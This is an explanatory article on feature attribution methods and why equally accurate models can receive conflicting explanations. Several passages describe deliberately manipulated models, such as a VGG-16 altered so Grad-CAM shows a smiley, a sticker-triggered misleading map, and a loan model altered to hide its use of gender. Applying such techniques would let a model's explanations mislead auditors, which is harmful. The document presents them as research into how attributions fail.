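Integrated gradients is better at removing ripples, but only those that vary along the path. In a model with one feature, adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) can change the gradient by 10, but completeness limits the change in the integrated score to 0.002. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000(x1 − x2)) to a model with duplicated features also changes no output by more than 0.001, but the ripple has a slope of 10 for feature 1 and −10 for feature 2 everywhere on the path, so the scores change from (w1, w2) to (w1 + 10, w2 − 10).

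Adding the same term to every logit also changes the map if F is a logit, but not if F is a probability. Averaging gradients along the path makes the tiny probability gradients in confident models less of a problem. In the earlier example with log-odds of 2x1, the gradient at x1 = 5 was almost zero, but integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives feature 1 a score of almost 0.5, the full rise in probability.

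### Shifting the inputs and choosing the baseline

The analyst has to choose the baseline, and changing how the data are encoded can change what the same baseline represents. Suppose a network computes 2x from a pixel whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A second network receives the brightness minus 1, so its inputs run from −1 to 0, and it computes 2(x + 1). Both networks output 2 for a white pixel and 0 for a black one, and both have a gradient of 2. But gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, gives a white pixel 2 in the first network and 0 in the second, and gives a black pixel 0 in the first and −2 in the second.

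In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues started with a network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift, so the network's outputs stayed the same. The raw gradients also stayed the same, but the maps from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline changed. Integrated gradients with a black image as the baseline did not change, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data.

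They then added a checkerboard to every image instead of a uniform shift. Those maps changed too, because a plain black image no longer corresponded to the original baseline. With a specially designed shift of at most 0.3 per pixel, both gradient times input and integrated gradients showed a hand-drawn cat as the explanation for a digit.

The cat would disappear from the integrated gradients map if the analyst added the same pattern to the baseline as to the images. The differences between input and baseline would then match across the two models, and so would the gradients along the path. The experiment therefore mainly shows that analysts should choose a baseline for what it represents, such as a page with no ink, and not for its numerical value. This is harder for data such as loan applicants' records, where nothing clearly represents the absence of a feature.

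The baseline can also make two models look more alike than they are, because a feature that equals its baseline value always gets a score of zero. With a black baseline, any two networks get a score of zero at every black pixel in an image of a digit, however differently they respond to ink there. Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying by the input causes a related problem, because the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background if black is 0.

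### SmoothGrad removes ripples

SmoothGrad replaces the gradient M(x) with an average over n noisy copies of the input:

(1/n) · Σ M(x + z)

Each z is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. Smilkov and colleagues found that setting s to 10–20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well, and that going beyond 50 copies made little visible difference. They suspected that gradients look noisy because they fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. To check, they gradually changed a photograph, along a short line, into another that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel changed significantly. This suggests that ordinary networks do contain something like the ripples in the constructed example, though it was a single illustration and the ripples may be slower.

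Averaging works well against such waves. The ripple ε·sin(mx) adds ε·m·cos(mx) to the gradient, and averaging over the noise multiplies this by exp(−m²s²/2). With s = 0.1, this leaves 61% of the wave's effect on the gradient when m = 10, about 1% when m = 30, and essentially none when m = 10,000.

SmoothGrad does solve the problem in one respect. Averaging gradients over noise gives the gradient of the averaged output. If two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, their fully averaged gradients can differ by at most about 0.8·ε/s in any direction, whatever the shape of the difference in outputs. For ε = 0.001 and s = 0.1, this limit is 0.008, compared with 10 for the raw gradient.

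However, the guarantee holds only with enough copies. With 50 copies, the fast ripple leaves a random error of about 1 in a feature's score, which is half the slope of the model in the earlier example. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 5,000 copies.

It also requires the models to agree on the noisy inputs, which are not realistic. With s = 0.1, the noise moves a handwritten digit about as far as turning eight black pixels white would, and almost all of that movement is in normal directions. Many of the noisy images aren't valid, since any given black pixel has a negative brightness in about half of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that samples outside the valid range add extra noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.6%.

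SmoothGrad may not help at all when models agree only on the data. It leaves the conflicting maps of the linear models unchanged, and it doesn't remove the effect of a term shared by all the logits unless the map explains the probability. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses two related methods, NoiseGrad, which perturbs the network's weights instead of the input, and FusionGrad, which perturbs both. These have the same limitation, because in a linear model the weight perturbations average out and leave the original weights.

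### Grad-CAM reads a hidden layer

Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer has many channels, and each channel is a small grid of activations, A_k. For the class score y, Grad-CAM computes

α_k = the average of ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) over all grid positions

map(i, j) = ReLU(Σ α_k · A_k(i, j))

where the sum runs over the channels. The map for VGG-16, a standard image network, therefore combines 512 channels into a grid of 14 by 14. Selvaraju and colleagues use the logit for y but note that it can be any differentiable output, which includes probabilities.

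Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to a layer's activations rather than pixels, but the same problem can arise there. Real images produce only some of the possible activations, and later layers can respond to the rest in any way without affecting the outputs on real images.

Grad-CAM can also give different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function, because it reads a hidden layer and their hidden layers can differ. Suppose that layer has one channel with activations a1 and a2 at two positions, and the score is a1 + a2. The channel's weight is 1, so activations of (3, 1) give a map of (3, 1). Now add a second channel that always equals (0, 100), and let the score be a1 + a2 plus 10 times the sum of the second channel, minus 1,000. The added terms cancel, so the score and its gradient with respect to the pixels stay the same for every possible image. But the second channel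 has a weight of 10, so the map changes from (3, 1) to (3, 1001).

In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) added a channel containing a smiley face to VGG-16. The Grad-CAM map then showed a smiley for every photograph. In theory the scores were unchanged, and ImageNet accuracy moved only from 71.592% to 71.594%, because of rounding. They also built a network whose maps looked normal unless the photograph contained a small sticker, which the map then highlighted. This network was as accurate as the original, with or without stickers.

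That last network added the same sawtooth ripple to every class's score. The ripple changed each score by at most 0.01 but had a very steep slope. Because it was the same for every class, it would have cancelled out in a map computed from probabilities. The smiley network doesn't rely on a term shared by all the scores, so using probabilities isn't a general defence against it.

Some internal differences don't change a Grad-CAM map. Multiplying a channel by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights for it by 10 leaves the map the same, because the channel's weight in the map falls by the same factor as its activations rise. Reordering the channels has no effect either. The smiley works because it adds a constant to the activations, just as Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to the pixels, and in both cases the method multiplies a gradient by values that include the constant.

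Viering and colleagues stress that Grad-CAM is "not 'broken'" and has proved useful for normally trained networks. They add that it's hard to rule out that ordinary training could produce a misleading network by accident. Their own misleading networks needed changes to the architecture that someone could spot by inspecting the code.

### Relevance propagation can split equal outputs differently

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. In the basic version, which Anders and colleagues use in their theory, neuron i receives this share of the relevance R_j of neuron j in the layer above:

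x_i·w_ji / (Σ x_i·w_ji + ε) · R_j

Here x_i is the neuron's activation, w_ji is the weight connecting it to neuron j, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. So each neuron gets credit in proportion to what it contributed to the neuron above.

Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that show why this violates implementation invariance:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

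g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks f and g differ only in where they subtract 1, and they give the same output on every input. At (3, 1), both output 1. In f, the last neuron receives 3 from the first feature and −1 from the second, which add up to 2, so the features get 3/2 and −1/2 of the relevance. g subtracts 1 before the last neuron, which therefore receives 2 and −1. These add up to 1, so the features get 2 and −1.

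| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, from (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Relevance propagation | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its value at a baseline, also gives different scores for the two networks.

Relevance propagation has the older problems too. Anders and colleagues proved their manipulation theorem for it as well as for gradients and gradient times input. In the duplicated-feature example, it returns (w1, w2) at the input (1, 1), as integrated gradients does. In some networks it is equivalent to gradient times input, as Kindermans and colleagues note, so a ripple can change it too. Lerma and Lucas say their argument about shared logit terms extends easily to relevance propagation and DeepLift.

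### Scoring the parts of a language model

Researchers who study how language models work often want to score internal parts, such as attention heads, instead of input features. The standard test is activation patching, which compares two similar prompts, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", which take a singular and a plural verb respectively. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation a with its value a + δ from the other prompt, and measures how much an output M, such as the probability of a singular verb, changes.

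Testing every component in this way is expensive, so many researchers use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ

Attribution patching multiplies a gradient by the difference between an activation and a baseline activation from another prompt. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in this estimate comes from nonlinear behaviour in the layers after the patched component. They add a second-order term, ½·δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. Applying the correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

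A more accurate estimate of patching still doesn't make the answer unique. Patching combines an activation from one prompt with the rest of the computation for another, a combination that may never occur when the model runs normally. Two models that agree on every prompt can respond differently to it. Even exact patching misses some effects if it changes only one component at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows this in an idealised setting where the components' joint effect is a cubic polynomial and the connections are linear apart from a constant. In that setting, patching one component at a time can't detect 30% of the possible dimensions of the joint effect with two components, and 71% with five.

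The estimates also vary a lot within one model. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits, small sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a task. When they computed effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's score typically varied between inputs by about half of its average. With attribution patching, the variation was often larger than the average.

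They then repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each data set, using a version of attribution patching based on integrated gradients. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index would share about 72% of their connections. Changing the settings sometimes mattered more than resampling the data. For one task in a small Llama model, changing how they combined scores and replaced activations lowered the index against the typical circuit to 0.09.

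This instability occurs within a single unchanged model, so it isn't attribution disagreement. Méloux and colleagues also distinguish it from non-identifiability, where even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. But comparing the circuits of two retrained models requires first knowing how much the circuits found for one model vary.

Some of the variation is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) weights the gradient at each step along the path by how much the activation changes in that step, instead of weighting all steps equally. With this change, the circuits found from different samples of prompts were as similar as before or more similar. Other variation seems to be real. In GPT-2 small, prompts for the singular-or-plural task fell into two groups according to their wording, and the two groups' circuits had almost nothing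 in common. Averaging over both groups may describe a circuit that the model uses for neither.

### Are the features inside a network unique?

Patching assumes the components are meaningful things to score. Srinivas argues the components are as arbitrary as gradients, because one can apply a complicated invertible transformation to a layer's activations and undo it in the next layer. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but may make its internal features unintelligible.

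Suppose a layer stores two values, h1 and h2, and the model outputs 2·h1. An equivalent model could store u = h1 + h2 and v = h1 − h2, and output u + v. When h1 rises from 0 to 1 and h2 stays at 0, attribution patching scores the two stored values as (2, 0) in the first model and (1, 1) in the second, for a total of 2 in both. This kind of mixing therefore changes the scores for individual values but not the score for a whole layer or attention head. The same mixing is possible in real transformers, whose layers communicate through a shared vector called the residual stream. As Setlur explains in *feature manifolds*, one can rotate this vector without changing the model's behaviour if one also rotates all the matrices that read from it or write to it.

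Srinivas cites two replies. The first is that some layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with individual neurons. ReLU, for example, acts on each neuron separately, so rotating its inputs and undoing the rotation afterwards generally changes the result. This rules out many transformations but not all of them, since f and g above both use ReLUs and still compute the same function through different intermediate values. The second reply is the linear representation hypothesis, that high-level concepts are linear functions of a network's features. If it's true, complicated nonlinear transformations are less of a concern. But more than one set of features can satisfy it, because a linear function of h1 and h2 is also a linear function of u and v. Srinivas accepts that both observations are important but thinks it is risky to rely on structure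 that training produced by accident.

A network can have several explanations even when all its weights are fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every subnetwork, and many did the task perfectly on their own. The neurons of a single subnetwork also had several consistent interpretations as logic gates, and two different algorithms matched the network's internal states perfectly. The researchers suggest that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, but does matter to someone who wants to know which algorithm it runs.

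The table shows whether each method's map can change while the outputs stay the same or, for a ripple, nearly the same.

| Method | Shared logit term | Fast ripple | Normal directions | Different internal layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Only if it explains a logit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradient times input | Only if it explains a logit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Integrated gradients | Only if it explains a logit | Yes, if the ripple runs across the path | Yes | No |
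| SmoothGrad | Only if it explains a logit | No, with enough samples | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM | Only if it explains a logit | Yes | Yes, in the space of activations | Yes |
| Relevance propagation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution patching | Only if it explains a single logit | Yes | Yes, in the space of activations | Yes |

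## Would a method that does not use gradients avoid it?

A method that does not use gradients would avoid part of the problem. Several popular attribution methods instead change the input, run the model again and record how the output changes, so small, rapid fluctuations in the output hardly affect them. But most of these methods run the model on inputs that never occur in the data, where equally good models can give different outputs.

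Three such methods are common:

- Occlusion replaces a feature, or a patch of an image, with a reference value and uses the change in the output as the score.
- LIME makes thousands of altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and fits a linear function to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients are the scores.
- SHAP estimates Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among its players. Here the players are the features.

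To define a Shapley value, let v(S) be the model's average output when we know only the features in the set S and fill in the others from a sample of data. With d features, feature i gets the score

φ_i = Σ [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. This amounts to revealing the features one at a time, recording how much each one changes v, and averaging over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

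### What querying the model fixes

An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs of the same model. If two models' outputs never differ by more than ε, their occlusion scores can't differ by more than 2ε. The same limit holds for Shapley values, which are weighted averages of such differences. If the models differ by the ripple 0.001·sin(10,000x), the limit is 0.002.

These methods also work for features that can't change by a small amount. For example, they detect the role of gender in the nonlinear loan model, but the gradient doesn't. Deleting a word from a text gives another text, so two models that agree on every possible text have the same occlusion scores, even if their gradients with respect to the embeddings are unrelated. A decision tree's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but SHAP can still score its features.

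However, the models' outputs have to match on the altered inputs too. In the duplicated-feature example, occluding feature 1 at the input (1, 1) with a reference value of 0 gives (0, 1), which cannot occur in the data. This lowers the output by w1, and occluding feature 2 lowers it by w2. The three perfectly fitting models therefore get the scores (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4), the same as they got from the gradient. LIME also gives these scores if it alters the two features independently, because the linear function it fits is then the model itself. Only occluding both features together gives the same score, 1, for all three models.

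### Two Shapley values for one model

Shapley values depend on how we fill in the features we don't know. The interventional version takes their values from randomly chosen rows of the data, while the conditional version uses only rows that match the known features. In the duplicated-feature example, knowing one feature tells us the other, so the two versions give different results.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
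|---|---|---|
| v with neither feature known | 0 | 0 |
| v with feature 1 known | w1 | w1 + w2 = 1 |
| v with feature 2 known | w2 | w1 + w2 = 1 |
| v with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score for feature 1 | w1 | 0.5 |
| Score for feature 2 | w2 | 0.5 |

In the conditional version, whichever of the two features we reveal first gets all the credit. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5 in every model that fits perfectly.

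Conditional Shapley values use only the model's outputs on inputs that can occur. If two models' outputs differ by at most ε on all such inputs, their conditional scores differ by at most 2ε. Projecting the gradient onto the data manifold's tangent directions gives a weaker guarantee, because a ripple in the model's output along the manifold can still change the projected gradient.

In the loan example, suppose half the applicants are men, gender is unrelated to income, and the average income is 0.3. For the man with an income of 0.5, the interventional Shapley values for gender, income and tax are (0.9, 0.02, 0) in the first model and (0.9, 80.02, −80) in the one the bank altered. The conditional values are (0.9, 0.01, 0.01) in both. They are also the same in the nonlinear model whose gradient hid the role of gender, and the split between income and tax no longer depends on the units.

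### Fidelity or agreement

The drawback of this agreement is that the conditional version gives feature 2 half of the credit even for the model with weights (1, 0), which ignores feature 2. If the data set contained a third copy of the feature, each copy would get a third of the credit, even though the model had not changed.

If men in the data earn more than women, a model that uses only income will generally get a nonzero conditional score for gender, which could mislead an auditor into thinking the model uses gender. The interventional score is zero, which correctly describes what the model computes. But the conditional score does show that the model's decisions are related to gender, which an auditor may also want to know.

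*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the treatment of absent features as a modelling decision and not just a matter of numerical accuracy. It cites a 2020 paper whose title sums up the choice, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The conditional version is also harder to compute. Few rows in a real table match an applicant's exact income, so one has to estimate how the features depend on each other, and errors in that estimate affect the scores.

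A method that does not use gradients would avoid the sensitivity to tiny ripples, which is specific to derivatives, but it could still give equally good models different maps. In the duplicated-feature example, no method can give a score of zero to whichever feature a model ignores and also give the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same map. This conflict affects any method that describes how one model uses its features when the data allow several models that use them differently.

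### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, state this conflict as a theorem about rankings. Each model f gives each feature j an importance φ_j(f), such as its average absolute SHAP value over many inputs. They define three properties that one might want a ranking of the features to have:

- It is faithful to a model f if it places j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
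- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if, for any two features, it places one above the other. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

The theorem says that no ranking can have all three properties if two of the models order some pair of features oppositely. The proof is short:

1. Suppose φ_j(f) > φ_k(f) in one model and φ_k(f′) > φ_j(f′) in another.
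2. A complete ranking must place one of these features above the other. Say it places j above k.
3. A stable ranking must use this order for f′ as well.
4. But a ranking that is faithful to f′ must place k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking places k above j instead, it contradicts f in the same way.

The models (1, 0) and (0, 1) are such a pair. We can give each model its own feature ranking and lose stability, use one ranking for both and lose faithfulness, or declare the features tied and lose completeness. The paper's remedy, DASH, averages importance over many retrained models and reports ties between interchangeable features.

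The theorem nearly restates its definitions, since one fixed order can't match two opposite ones. Caraker and colleagues, who call the proof deliberately simple, checked it in the proof assistant Lean. Its only assumption is that the opposite orderings exist. The theorem doesn't establish how often they exist or how large the differences are.

Their quantitative results rest on further axioms. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from a sequence of decision trees, they assume formulas for the number of splits and that a feature's importance is proportional to how often the trees split on it. These assumptions imply that the dominant feature in a group with correlation ρ is 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important as each of the others. At ρ = 0.9 this ratio is 5.3, but in their simulations the ratio of split counts was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. Lean can confirm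 that the formula follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real trees. Caraker and colleagues call these formulas order-of-magnitude predictions.

They also prove that the impossibility holds for conditional Shapley values when two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. This is consistent with the equal scores in the duplicated-feature example, because the proof compares models that have equal average loss but can give different outputs on individual rows. Suppose x1 and x2 are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the target is their average. A model that outputs x1 and a model that outputs x2 then have the same loss but usually give different outputs. At (1, 1), where both output 1, their conditional Shapley values are (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55). The order of the features still flips, but the scores are much closer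 than the interventional ones, which are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

### How often do rankings flip?

To see how common such flips are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public data sets. They computed each feature's average absolute SHAP value and looked at pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one of these pairs, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature was more important. By this standard, 52 of the data sets (68%) were unstable, and derivatives were not the cause because the models were trees.

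A single pair is enough to make a data set unstable, so the figure doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are unreliable. The share of unstable data sets was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more, partly because more features make more pairs.

Caraker and colleagues regard 68% as a conservative estimate, because 20 models often miss a pair whose true flip rate is right at the threshold. But a pair with a lower flip rate can also cross the threshold by chance. They calculate that a pair that flips in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of crossing it. If a data set had 20 such pairs, all independent, at least one would cross it 79% of the time.

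Two features swap ranks between models only when they are both correlated and about equally useful. In a set of breast cancer measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between models. In a set of 32,581 loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed, because the models relied on age about three times as much.

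On the breast cancer data, 37% of all feature pairs were unstable for gradient-boosted trees and 87% for neural networks. Each seed also changed the split between training and test data, which adds to the instability. When the team fixed the split, the figure for the trees fell to 23%.

Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the model's performance drops, was even less stable than SHAP for the trees, with 91% of pairs unstable. Of the pairs that were unstable under SHAP, 97% were also unstable under permutation importance. Caraker and colleagues take this as evidence that correlated features cause the instability, but chance alone would produce an overlap of about 91%, so 97% is only slightly higher than expected.

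### A different impossibility, for one model

An earlier theorem with a similar name addresses a different problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who uses a single model's scores to infer how its output would change if a feature changed. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. The scores must add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, and if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. SHAP, in its usual interventional form, and integrated gradients have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as proving that these properties can't coexist, which is wrong.)

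One feature is enough to show the problem. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any method whose scores add up to the change in output must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. But raising x from 1 to 1.01 raises f to 1.01 and lowers g to about 0.99, so a positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature will increase the output. The gradients at x = 1, which are 1 for f and −1 for g, correctly distinguish the two models.

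Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks of reasonable size, nobody can use such scores to answer this kind of question with a better guarantee than random guessing. This is a worst-case result over the models in the class, but they also report average-case failures in experiments on eight standard data sets. For very small changes, they find the plain gradient more reliable than SHAP or integrated gradients.

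Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that models that behave differently can get the same scores. The theorem on attribution disagreement describes the opposite failure, in which models that behave the same on the data get different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model many times to find out. That can solve the first problem but not the second, because the models (1, 0) and (0, 1) do respond differently when only feature 1 changes.

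### Does the type of model matter more than retraining?

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP values between different types of model. The main study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 data sets, kept the test inputs for which all five predicted the same label, and calculated the rank correlation between the SHAP values of each pair of models. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

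The difference was clear on the Adult census data set. When both models gave a person the same label, a gradient-boosted model relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might therefore flag only the logistic regression model.

The explanations differ partly because a linear model can't represent interactions, such as experience mattering more for people with more education. A tree can, so the two models generally give different probabilities even when their labels match. Their explanations can therefore disagree because the models behave differently on real inputs, and not just on inputs that never occur.

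Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model, rather than random variation in training, drives the disagreement. The paper's strongest evidence is an experiment with fixed data splits, in which explanations from gradient-boosted models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between gradient boosting and logistic regression. But Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost, the gradient-boosting software used, produces identical rankings for every seed unless it samples rows or columns at random. It doesn't do this by default, so the perfect correlation probably comes from comparing identical models.

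A further comparison that included neural networks fits the conclusion less well:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Explanations from two neural networks differed almost as much as explanations from two models of different types. Thackshanaramana treats this result as a limitation and suggests that the way neural networks train adds a second source of instability that the paper's theory doesn't cover.

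The size of the gap also depends on the attribution method. In the main study, which used SHAP, the average correlation was 0.26 higher between two tree-based models than between a tree-based and a linear one. With LIME, on five of the data sets, it was only 0.08 higher. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that some of the disagreement may be specific to SHAP.

### Noise from the explainer itself

SHAP, like SmoothGrad, can add its own sampling noise. Computing Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every possible set of features, so SHAP usually samples some of the sets and fills in absent features from a small sample of the data. Hwang and colleagues show a loan applicant for whom two SHAP runs on the same model shared none of their top three features.

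To compare this noise with the effect of retraining, they first varied the model's seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed, then kept the model fixed and varied the 100 rows used to fill in absent features. Retraining generally changed the scores more on the two small data sets (392 and 988 rows), while the explainer's sampling changed them more on the two large ones (about 45,000 rows each). They could not fully control how SHAP samples the sets of features, so the comparison does not perfectly separate the two effects.

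The noise sometimes changed the top feature. For a transformer trained on a large credit data set, two runs on the same model disagreed about the most important feature in 43% of comparisons. The Euclidean distances between the scores were small, but many features had similar scores, so a slight change could reorder them.

Averaging over many inputs should reduce this noise. Caraker and colleagues ran SHAP 20 times on one neural network trained on the breast cancer data and ranked the features by their average scores. 11% of feature pairs were unstable, compared with 87% when they changed the network. Using 200 background rows instead of 50 reduced the 11% to 4%. Sampling noise therefore can't explain most of the instability they found between networks.

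Another way to make repeated runs agree is to replace the random background rows with a fixed number of representative points, found by clustering the data. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But it changes the distribution used to fill in absent features, which changes the Shapley values that SHAP is estimating. On the large credit data set, the top three features often differed from those found using the full training data as background.

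## Can training make gradients less arbitrary?

One can train the model so that its gradient has less room to vary, instead of repairing the map after training. Srinivas recommends, as a "simple fix," making the model robust and as smooth as possible. Smoothness removes ripples, but it doesn't by itself determine the gradient in normal directions.

### How smoothness limits the difference

Let d be the difference between two models' outputs along some direction. Suppose d stays between −e and e throughout a neighbourhood of x, and its second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes, never exceeds M in size. We can then limit the slope s of d at x as follows.

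1. Over a step of length h forwards, the slope can fall by at most M per unit of distance, so d rises by at least s·h − M·h²/2.
2. By the same reasoning, d rises by at least this much between x − h and x.
3. The total rise is at least 2s·h − M·h². It can't exceed 2e, because d stays between −e and e.
4. Therefore s ≤ e/h + M·h/2. The right-hand side is smallest when h = √(2e/M), which gives s ≤ √(2eM).

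The neighbourhood must extend at least √(2e/M) to either side of x. With many features, the argument works along any straight line, so the difference between the two gradients also has length at most √(2eM).

The ripple 0.001·sin(10,000x) has a second derivative of up to 100,000, so the bound on the difference in slope is about 14, and the true difference is 10. If training kept M down to 10, two models whose outputs agreed to within 0.001 could differ in slope by at most 0.14. Their outputs would need to agree only at points within 0.014 of the input being explained.

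ReLU networks have sharp corners, where the second derivative doesn't exist. Researchers who want the guarantee therefore often replace ReLU with softplus, a rounded version with a setting β. The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4, so a smaller β gives a smoother network.

Smoothness alone doesn't make models' gradients agree. The duplicated-feature models are linear, so M is zero, yet their gradients conflict. The bound doesn't apply to them because any neighbourhood of a data point includes points off the line x1 = x2, where their outputs differ.

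Smoothness does help with finite samples. If two models agree exactly at points 0.1 apart along the manifold and M is 10, their slopes between those points differ by at most 0.5. Without a limit on M, they could differ by any amount.

### Pushing the normal part towards zero

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a reason why robust training might settle the normal part too. One of the methods they consider, gradient-norm regularisation, adds λ times the squared length of the gradient to the loss. By Pythagoras' theorem, this penalty is the sum of two parts:

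λ·(tangent part)² + λ·(normal part)²

Shrinking the normal part of the gradient doesn't reduce accuracy on the data, but shrinking the tangent part eventually does, because it makes the model respond less to real differences between inputs. Training should therefore remove the normal part first and leave the tangent part, which the data determine. With the duplicated feature, the tangent part is (0.5, 0.5).

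In a linear model this penalty is the same as weight decay, but in a deeper network it can have effects that weight decay doesn't. In the earlier model with a separate two-layer path for each feature, weight decay left a gradient of (0.8, 0.2) uneven however long training continued. A gradient penalty directly penalizes the gradient's squared length, which is 0.68 for (0.8, 0.2) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so training would keep moving towards the even split.

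Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if noise in normal directions accounts for a small share of its total response to noise. They prove that, for very small noise, this share equals the fraction of the gradient's squared length that comes from its normal part. That fraction is 0.5 for the model (1, 0), 0.99 for (5, −4) and zero for (0.5, 0.5).

To test the idea, they trained ResNet-18 image networks on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods at many strengths, and estimated the tangent directions with an autoencoder. Networks with little or no regularisation responded more to normal perturbations than to tangent ones of the same size. As regularisation increased, the response to normal perturbations fell steadily, while the tangent response stayed about the same. Beyond some point the tangent response also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The argument predicts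 this order, but they acknowledge having no rigorous proof that robust training must produce it.

This kind of training changes the model itself, rather than projecting a finished map, so the model's raw gradient remains faithful. In the loan example, a linear model with the weights (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) would make the same decisions as the bank's altered model on current applicants. Its scores would barely move if the tax rate rose slightly, unlike the altered model's scores.

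However, a gradient penalty can backfire when a feature takes only a few separate values. The nonlinear loan model's slope for gender was zero for every applicant, so a penalty on gradients at the data points would favour it over the linear model and reward the bank for hiding the discrimination. In principle, a flexible network could even have zero gradient at every training example and still give the right answers. Limiting the second derivative makes this harder, because the output then needs some distance to change.

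### Why do ordinary gradients have any structure?

The gradient maps of ordinary networks are noisy, but they often show the outline of the object. This is surprising, because the predictions leave so much of the gradient undetermined. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the outline appears because a classifier contains a hidden model of what images look like.

Suppose exp(f_i(x)), where f_i is the logit for class i, is proportional to the probability density of images x in class i. Applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives the usual softmax probabilities, so this interpretation fits any softmax classifier. The logit's gradient is then the gradient of log p(x | class i), which points towards images more typical of the class. Adding the same function of x to every logit changes this implicit density but not the classifier's probabilities. One hypothesis is that logit-gradient maps have structure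 when the implicit density happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

They tested it by changing the density on purpose. Score matching trains a density model by minimising the average, over real data, of

(sum of the second derivatives of log p) + ½·(length of the gradient of log p)²

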